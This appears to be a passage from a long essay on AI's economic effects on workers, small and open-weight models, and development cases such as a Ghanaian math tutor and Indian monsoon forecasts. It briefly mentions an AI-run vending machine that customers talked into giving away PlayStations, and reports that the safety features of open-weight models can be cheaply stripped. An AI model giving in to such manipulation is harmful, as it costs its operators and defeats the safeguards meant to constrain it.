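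That advice conflicts with the proposal of Acemoglu and colleagues, who rank new tasks above shared skills. The two sides agree more on the underlying economics. Acemoglu and colleagues also write that it matters which tasks automation takes over, and their best-documented example fits the argument of Agrawal and colleagues well. The couriers' app automated one task, the phone call, which opened the job's other tasks to people who had been shut out. Agrawal and colleagues leave open whether the owners of AI will have enough market power to keep the gains for themselves.

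Tadepalli (2026), in *There's no such thing as pro-worker AI*, goes further and argues that AI's effect on labor is a property of the economy, not of the AI. The argument rests on the kind of growth in demand that Bessen described in cotton, and it is a good reason to distrust labels like "pro-worker". But it concerns the number of jobs, and design can still affect who is able to do a job. The couriers would not have gained if the platform's programmers had written a different app.

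### When the assistant can do the whole job

Acemoglu and colleagues expect AI to be more effective at collaboration than at automation, because it makes mistakes. An automated system has to be nearly flawless. As an example of automation failing, they cite an AI-run vending machine that customers persuaded to give away PlayStations and stock live fish. A tool that assists an expert can be wrong fairly often and still be useful, because the expert will catch the errors.

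By late 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks on their own that would take a skilled person a day or more. They still fail sometimes, but an employer can get reliable results from an unreliable agent if checking its work is cheap. Suppose a programmer who earns $60 an hour needs eight hours for a task, which costs $480. With an AI assistant, the task takes six hours and costs $360. An agent attempts it alone for $20, and the programmer spends an hour, or $60, checking the result. If the agent fails half the time and the programmer then does the task from scratch, the average cost is $320. The agent is cheaper than the assistant at any success rate above about 42 percent.

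If checking took five hours instead of one, using the agent would cost $560 on average, more than having the programmer work alone. Whether collaboration is better therefore depends on how long checking takes, how much harm a missed error would do, and how often the AI is wrong. Programmers can run automatic tests on code in minutes, but checking an aircraft repair may take nearly as long as doing it, and a missed fault can kill people. The premise of Acemoglu and colleagues looks sound for aircraft mechanics but increasingly weak for programmers.

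Acemoglu defended a version of the premise in his July essay. He expects AI to replace less than 5 percent of work in the next ten years, and says that its achievements in coding come from laboratory conditions where the context is clear. He compares AI to the dictation program Dragon NaturallySpeaking, which was 95 percent accurate in 1997 but brought consumers few benefits for two decades because of corporate takeovers, poorly chosen markets and compatibility problems. Software development has already moved past his description. Balepur and colleagues describe agents writing most of the code while programmers give instructions and review the results. The 5 percent forecast could still turn out to be right, since it covers the whole economy, including manual work, and companies can take years to reorganize. But the argument for it would have to rest more on slow adoption and less on unreliability.

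In an October debate, *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026), Acemoglu adds that people mistake goal-driven, autonomous behavior for intelligence, when even plants and insects behave that way. The distinction may matter for safety, but it matters less for pay, because an employer compares the cost of two ways to finish a task, whether or not the machine is intelligent.

Better agents also make it easier to turn an assistant into a replacement for workers. Acemoglu and colleagues write that pro-worker AI "is not a fundamentally distinct technology", only a different vision of how to use it. At a company like Schneider Electric, the software can record every correction an engineer makes. Suppose engineers approve 60 of every 100 drafts unchanged this year and 95 next year. Management can then see which kinds of report no longer need an engineer and send those straight to the customer.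 The engineers' corrections may have helped improve the drafts. A developer could sell the assistant under a contract that requires human review, but a company that wanted to drop the review could buy from another developer.

Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, discusses what happens before that point. He quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who said in May 2026 that if AI automates 90 percent of a job, everyone does the other 10 percent. A lawyer who no longer reviews routine documents has more time for the client's aims and strategy. But if each case takes a tenth of the time, a law firm needs ten times as many cases, or ten times as much thought about each one, to keep all its lawyers busy. The remaining 10 percent also shrinks if AI learns to do that work.

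*Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) describes two possible futures. In one, the main difficulty is moving people from old kinds of expertise to new ones, and tools like AMT Liftoff would be very useful. In the other, cheaper and more capable machines make human expertise lose its economic value, and the main difficulty is keeping democracy stable when most people can no longer earn a good living from work. Korinek and Stiglitz's threshold, beyond which redistribution does more for workers than steering technology, marks a similar change.

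Until then, companies need people who can check what agents produce, and Balepur and colleagues' results suggest that working with agents does not train them. The students who relied on the agent understood less of the code they would have had to check. If this lengthens the check from one hour to five, the employer in the example loses the whole advantage of the agent. Employers therefore have a reason to use slower tools that teach, but a company that does so pays for the lost time, and a rival can then hire the programmer, so each company would rather let another do the training. Governments have long dealt with this standard market failure by paying for education, and it gives them a more precise reason to fund tools that build skill than the general aim of helping workers.

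## Small, local and open-weight AI models

Most of the strongest AI models run in their developers' data centers. A company that wants a tool to train its programmers or an agent to replace some of them has to pay one of a few developers for access. Smaller models and models that anyone can download could make users less dependent on those developers. Some supporters of these models also hope that cheap models will reach people whom large companies neglect, much as Schumacher hoped cheap workplaces would.

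### Size, location and access

"Small", "local" and "open-weight" describe different properties of an AI model, though people often use them interchangeably. A *small model* has few enough parameters (the numbers that store what it learned in training) to run on modest hardware. A *local model* runs on the user's own device or server. An *open-weight model* has parameters, also called weights, that anyone can download. Gemini Nano, which Google builds into some phones, is small and local, but Google does not publish its weights. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in 2025, is open-weight but has about a trillion parameters. Few people own a machine that can run it, so most users have to access it over the internet.

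A model has to fit into the memory of the machine that runs it:

*memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter / 8*

| Parameters | Memory at 16 bits | Memory at 4 bits | What can run the 4-bit version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 8 GB | 2 GB | A recent phone |
| 30 billion | 60 GB | 15 GB | A well-equipped laptop |
| 105 billion | 210 GB | 53 GB | A server with one large AI chip |
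| 1 trillion | 2,000 GB | 500 GB | A server with many AI chips |

Going from 16 bits to 4 is an example of *quantization*, which means storing each parameter less precisely. Four bits can represent only 16 values. If these are evenly spaced from −1 to 1, a parameter of 0.37 becomes 0.33. Rounding billions of parameters this way makes a model's answers slightly worse, and quality usually falls quickly below 4 bits.

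Memory also limits speed, because a simple model uses all its parameters for every token (a word or part of a word) it writes. If a phone can read 50 GB from memory each second, a 2 GB model can write 25 tokens a second. A 500 GB model would need ten seconds for each token, even if it fitted in the phone's memory. Many large models use only some of their parameters at a time, which makes them faster but doesn't reduce the memory they need.

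Another way to get a small model is *distillation*, in which developers train a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". Ordinary text shows the student only which word came next, such as "maize" after "the farmer planted". The teacher can supply a probability for every possible next word, perhaps 40 percent for "maize" and 30 percent for "rice", so the student learns more from each sentence. Developers can also train the student on the teacher's written answers, which doesn't require access to the teacher's parameters.

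One company can pay to develop an AI ability, and another can copy much of it cheaply. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), which investigated Chinese AI models jointly with the House committee on China, says federal investigators found that major Chinese developers had used fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models.

### What small models can do

The World Bank's World Development Report, *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), shows how fast small models have improved. In 2022, the smallest model about as capable as the first ChatGPT had 540 billion parameters. By 2024, the smallest had 3.8 billion, which take up less than 2 GB when stored at 4 bits each. The price of a fixed amount of output at that level of capability fell from about $20 to a few cents.

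For a narrow task, a small model can be better than a large one. The World Bank describes a small model that beat a much larger one at detecting hate speech on Nigerian Twitter after researchers trained it further for that task. Nuru, an app that diagnoses crop diseases from a photograph of a leaf, runs on a phone without an internet connection and was more accurate than agricultural advisers.

Small models do worst on long or open-ended work. If a task takes 50 steps and a single mistake ruins it, a model that gets 99 percent of its steps right will finish 61 percent of such tasks, while one that gets 95 percent right will finish 8 percent. A small difference in reliability can therefore determine whether a model completes a day's programming or needs constant help. Small models also store fewer facts, though developers can partly make up for this by connecting them to a database. In late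 2026 a phone can run a useful translator or tutor, but not an agent as capable as the best ones in data centers.

### The World Bank's case for "small AI"

The "small AI" that the World Bank recommends to poor countries includes any application that works with the electricity, connections and skills people already have, even if a large model in a distant data center does the computing. Ask Viamo Anything, for instance, answers spoken questions over an ordinary phone call, so people can use it without a smartphone or the ability to read.

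These complementary inputs are often missing. In low-income countries, less than half of the population has electricity and only about a quarter has internet access. Worldwide, 3.4 billion people do not use mobile internet, but 3.1 billion of them live within range of a signal, so for most the obstacle is cost or something else, not coverage. A local model saves data costs but requires a phone with enough memory, while a voice service works on the cheapest phone but needs a signal. Which design reaches poorer people therefore depends on the place.

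Even a tool that people can reach may fit their circumstances badly, as seeds bred for another region's pests do. The World Bank describes four kinds of mismatch:

- Models often do much worse in languages with little digital text. In one set of tests, they were about 45 percentage points less accurate in 16 African languages than in English and French.
- They may know the formal version of a language but not its dialects. When a researcher replaced one key word in formal Arabic sentences with its Egyptian equivalent, a leading model's accuracy fell from 94 percent to about 65 percent.
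- A model trained on one country's population may fail in another. A model for identifying COVID-19 patients, which an Oxford group trained on British hospital records, performed much worse on patients from two hospitals in Vietnam.
- Models can reproduce the assumptions of the people who wrote their training data. Several models from rich countries repeatedly linked good qualities to some groups in India and bad ones to others.

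A smaller model does not solve these problems by itself, and may know even less of a minority language than a large one. The World Bank notes that the newest large models are becoming more reliable in languages such as the 13 official languages of Mali. Open weights help more directly, because a local organization can train the model further on its own data. The Kenyan service PROMPTS, which answers questions from new and expectant mothers, uses a Swahili version of Meta's open-weight model Llama. In a trial at 40 health facilities, women with access to PROMPTS learned more and sought care more often.

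The World Bank acknowledges that companies may never build such tools, because the people who would benefit cannot pay enough. It suggests that governments share data, provide computing power and buy tools that work offline. India gave the company Sarvam AI access to more than 4,000 advanced chips for six months. In February 2026, Sarvam released two models trained in India, with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters. Both are small compared with the largest models but still too big to run on a phone.

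### A mathematics tutor in Ghana

One of the World Bank's main examples is Rori, a mathematics tutor that pupils message on WhatsApp. Rising Academies, a network of schools, designed it around more than 500 short lessons. If a pupil struggles with a question, Rori gives a hint and then a worked solution. Pupils can use a cheap phone and a slow connection because a large model in the cloud interprets their messages.

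Henkel, Horne-Robinson and colleagues (2024), in *Effective and Scalable Math Support*, tested Rori in 11 of the network's schools in Ghana. They randomly chose five schools whose pupils would use it for two half-hour sessions a week during study hall, with a teacher present for technical problems. Pupils at the other six schools had their usual lessons. All took the same 35-question test in February and August 2023. Pupils with Rori improved by 5.1 points and the others by 2.1. The difference was 0.36 standard deviations, which the researchers compare to an extra year of learning. They estimate that adding a pupil costs about $5 a year.

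The gain looks large, but the reported statistics overstate the evidence for it. The researchers assigned whole schools but analyzed the 477 pupils as if each had been assigned separately. A good new teacher, for example, can raise the scores of everyone in a school. If results within schools were even modestly alike (a correlation of 0.1), the margin of error would more than double, and the gain would fall just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

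Many pupils also missed the second test, 100 of the 336 who started in the Rori schools and 60 of the 301 in the other schools. This could affect the result if the missing pupils would have improved less, although Henkel and colleagues say it should not, because they measured each pupil's improvement. Pupils with Rori may also have spent more time on mathematics, so the study cannot separate the tutor's effect from that of an extra hour of practice.

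Other trials suggest smaller gains. The World Bank reports a review that combined 17 estimates from six studies of AI tutoring and found an average improvement of 0.12 standard deviations. Rori's estimate was the second largest. At $5 a pupil, even a third of Rori's measured effect would be good value, and the gain would go to the pupils because the school pays for the tool. The gain might not last without a teacher in the room, since ordinary chatbots have made it easy for students to copy answers.

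### Eye screening and monsoon forecasts

A good AI model was poorly suited to the Thai clinics that used it. Google Health developed the model to detect diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes, in photographs of the retina. Emma Beede and colleagues studied its use in 11 clinics for a 2020 paper that the World Bank cites. The model rejected more than 20 percent of the nurses' photographs because the lighting differed from that in its training images. Uploads that took seconds in the laboratory took over a minute in the clinics, and one clinic lost its connection for two hours.

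When the tool rejected a photograph, some nurses read the patient's medical history and discharged the patient if the disease seemed unlikely, because the specialists were far away. A model running on a computer in the clinic would have avoided the slow uploads but not the lighting problem. The designers had also chosen to make the tool reject unclear photographs instead of guessing. That is sensible in a laboratory, but it was a burden on patients who could not easily travel to a specialist.

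Later results for similar tools were better. In Bangladesh, clinics with AI screening examined 39.5 percent more patients a day. In Rwanda, patients who received an AI result were 30.1 percent more likely to follow up on a referral than those who had to wait for a person to grade their photographs. The Thai problems therefore came from one tool in particular conditions, and engineers could fix many of them.

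Weather forecasts are easier to deliver than eye examinations because farmers need only a date. In the Indian state of Telangana, the monsoon brings 80 percent of the year's rain, but its arrival date varies and the state had no official forecast of it. NBER's *Weather Forecasts and Farming Practices in India* (2024) summarizes a trial in 250 villages. Researchers gave farmers in randomly chosen villages a forecast of the monsoon's arrival four to six weeks ahead. Farmers in some other villages got free insurance against a late monsoon, and the rest got neither.

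The same forecast was bad news for farmers who had expected an early monsoon and good news for those who had expected a late one:

| Change compared with farmers without a forecast | Had expected an early monsoon | Had expected a late monsoon |
|---|---|---|
| Land planted | 22 percent less | 15 percent more |
| Spending on farming | 10 percent less | 34 percent more |
| Likelihood of adding a crop | 32 percent lower | 40 percent higher |
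| Farm profits | Lower | No change |

Farmers who got bad news from the forecast put more into other businesses. Their profits from those businesses rose 47 percent, and their savings minus debts rose by $560. Farmers who got good news harvested more but spent the extra income on seeds, fertilizer and other inputs. In *Long-Range Forecasts As Climate Adaptation*, Burlig, Jina and colleagues now report that good news also raised farm profits, at least for some farmers. Both groups could act on the forecast themselves, so their gains didn't depend on an employer or seller.

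The trial measured the value of a good forecast, not of a small AI model. According to J-PAL, a research center that specializes in randomized trials, the forecast came from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research and would have been right about 73 percent of the time over the past 50 years. A wrong forecast can hurt a farmer who trusts it. If extra planting earns $100 when the monsoon is early and loses $100 when it is late, and both are equally likely, planting extra every year gains nothing on average. Planting extra only when the forecast is for an early monsoon gains an average of $46 in those years, but the farmer still loses $100 in about one in four of those years.

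AI makes such forecasts cheaper to produce. Training an AI weather model takes a lot of computing, but the World Bank says a laptop may be enough to run one. *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (2026) tested how well six AI weather models predicted the arrival of the Indian monsoon. The results helped India's agriculture ministry choose two of them for forecasts that reached 38 million farmers in 2025.

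The designers also changed what the forecast predicted. *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (2026) explains that farmers did not regard rain in April or May as the monsoon, even when it met a standard scientific definition. The forecasts therefore ignored rain that fell before the monsoon had reached Kerala, in the far south. This cost little and made the forecast more useful to farmers. But 38 million farmers, unlike those in a 250-village trial, can affect prices. If most of them plant more after a favorable forecast, some of the gain will go to people who buy food, through lower prices.

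### A business mentor in Kenya

A tool can work on people's phones and still help only some of them. Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, gave Kenyan business owners an AI mentor on WhatsApp. It ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, with instructions that described small Kenyan businesses, without which the model might suggest that a shopkeeper seek venture capital. The mentor answered each question with three to five practical suggestions, explaining the benefits of each and how to carry it out.

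The researchers recruited 640 owners through Facebook advertisements. The median owner was 26, had a college degree and had been in business for a year. The researchers randomly assigned half to get the mentor and the other half to get a standard business guide, then surveyed the owners four times over the next two months about revenue and profits.

On average, the mentor had no detectable effect. But owners whose businesses had been doing worse than the median lost nearly 10 percent in revenue and profits, while the others gained about 15 percent. The gain is less certain because it was statistically significant only by a lenient standard. If a weak business earned $50 a month and a strong one $200, these changes would widen the gap from $150 to $185.

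In the 2024 draft, the researchers suggested that weaker owners did worse because they asked for help with harder problems. In the published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, they conclude that the two groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, but chose different suggestions to act on. The difference in results would then come from the owners' judgment, which the mentor did not supply.

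This helps explain why the call-center assistant helped the weakest workers most and the Kenyan mentor did not. Call-center agents could quickly see whether a suggested reply worked, but shop owners had to choose among several plausible plans, pay for one and wait weeks for the result. Rori's pupils also had less to judge, because a mathematics question has a right answer and the program chose the next lesson. A mentor that recommended one cheap, reversible step at a time might do less harm to weak businesses, but the experiment did not include one.

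### Who earns when the weights are free

Companies that use a model with free weights don't pay a developer for the model, but they still pay other costs, such as computing. Suppose a developer charges a company 3 cents to summarize a customer's call with a closed model, and 1 cent of that pays for computing. If an open-weight model does the job equally well, the company can rent the computing for 1 cent and save 2 cents. Competition may force it to pass some of the saving on to customers. The cloud company and the chip maker still get 1 cent per summary between them, and they earn more if the lower price leads to more summaries.

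Companies already use open weights this way. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customized versions of Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on servers in the United States. The models help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and summarize about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash, a food delivery company, has deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run, and neither company has paid a Chinese developer anything.

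Chip makers benefit from both closed and open models. In the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, had revenue of about $130 billion and kept about 75 cents of every dollar after production costs. Nvidia also publishes its own open-weight models, which makes sense because it sells the hardware they need. Phone and laptop makers could also gain if local models lead people to buy devices with more memory.

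Developers that give away their model weights need another source of income. The House committees say that leading Chinese developers are losing a lot of money and receive support from state investment funds and subsidized computing. If so, Chinese taxpayers and investors are paying part of the cost of Airbnb's summaries, much as German electricity customers helped pay for cheap solar panels abroad. The committees' chairmen want to promote American alternatives, so they have reason to emphasize the dangers, but the companies' own accounts of why they use the models don't rely on the committees' claims.

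Open-weight models that are free now may not stay free. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that new licenses require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. Weights that a company has already downloaded are hard to take back, but its copy will fall behind newer models. DoorDash estimated that it would need six months to replace one Chinese model inside a larger system. Closed models could also become more expensive, because AI companies are selling below cost to win customers, according to the World Bank.

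An organization's size affects whether it can use free model weights cheaply. Suppose a server costs $20,000 a year plus 0.1 cents per request, and a commercial service charges 1 cent per request. The server is cheaper only above about 2.2 million requests a year. A clinic making 20,000 requests a year would pay the service $200, far less than the server costs. Like the tomato harvester, a private server suits organizations that can use it heavily. Small users still benefit if several cloud companies offer the same open model and compete on price.

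### How long closed developers stay ahead

A closed developer can charge well above the cost of computing only while nobody offers an equally good free model. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have been four months behind the best closed ones on average, a gap similar to the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found a lag of four to six months on tests whose questions are public, but eight to ten months on private ones. The private tests are probably a better guide, because developers can train on public questions, deliberately or not. The same analysis found that the gap was smallest around January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model.

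Profits depend heavily on the length of the lag. If customers buy a million units of a new ability each month and the developer earns $7 on each, a four-month lead brings in $28 million and a ten-month lead $70 million. Once the lead ends, the price falls toward the cost of computing. Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, describes a perpetual catch-up in which closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible while open models make older tasks cheap. On this account, closed developers earn most from difficult work such as long programming tasks, and the gains from routine work go to the companies that use AI and perhaps their customers.

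Some of the gains from open weights also reach people who could never have paid a developer. A Kenyan nonprofit used Llama to build the Swahili model for PROMPTS, a service in which more than 3 million women have enrolled. Airbnb and PROMPTS both use free weights, but who gains depends largely on whether the organization using them wants to cut its costs or help its users.

### Cheaper models and cheaper automation

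Small models often do best at work that people are paid to do. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that companies will increasingly use open models for repetitive automation. Smalley's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026) reports that Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, used Chinese models for customer assistance, coding and inventory. Cheaper models make it less expensive to replace customer support workers as well as to assist them.

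The World Bank expects low wages to protect many jobs in poor countries. Shops there seldom install automatic checkouts because cashiers cost less than the cameras, software and maintenance. Garment factories in Bangladesh and Cambodia have made little use of automatic sewing machines for the same reason. The evidence on AI so far is consistent with this, since the World Bank reports that ChatGPT has displaced far more jobs in high-income countries than elsewhere.

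Low wages protect workers less from software than from physical machines. Suppose a clerk takes three minutes to summarize a customer's call. The summary costs $1 if the clerk earns $20 an hour and 10 cents if the clerk earns $2. A closed model that charges 15 cents would replace the higher-paid clerk but not the lower-paid one. An open-weight model that costs 1 cent to run would replace both. Cheap models could therefore do the most new harm to office workers in countries where low pay had kept them competitive, including the countries that the World Bank hopes small AI will help.

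A developer who publishes a model's weights has little control over how others use it. A license can forbid certain uses, but the developer cannot easily see what a company does on its own servers, and the company can train the model further for a different job. Built-in safety features are also easy to remove. The House committees estimated that removing them from one powerful Chinese model would cost a few thousand dollars in computing.

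Governments would also find such models harder to steer. Korinek and Stiglitz propose a tax on technology that lowers wages, but a company that runs a free model on its own computers may record no AI purchase on which to base the tax. A government could tax chips or electricity instead, but the same rate would then apply to a tutor like Rori and a program that replaces clerks.
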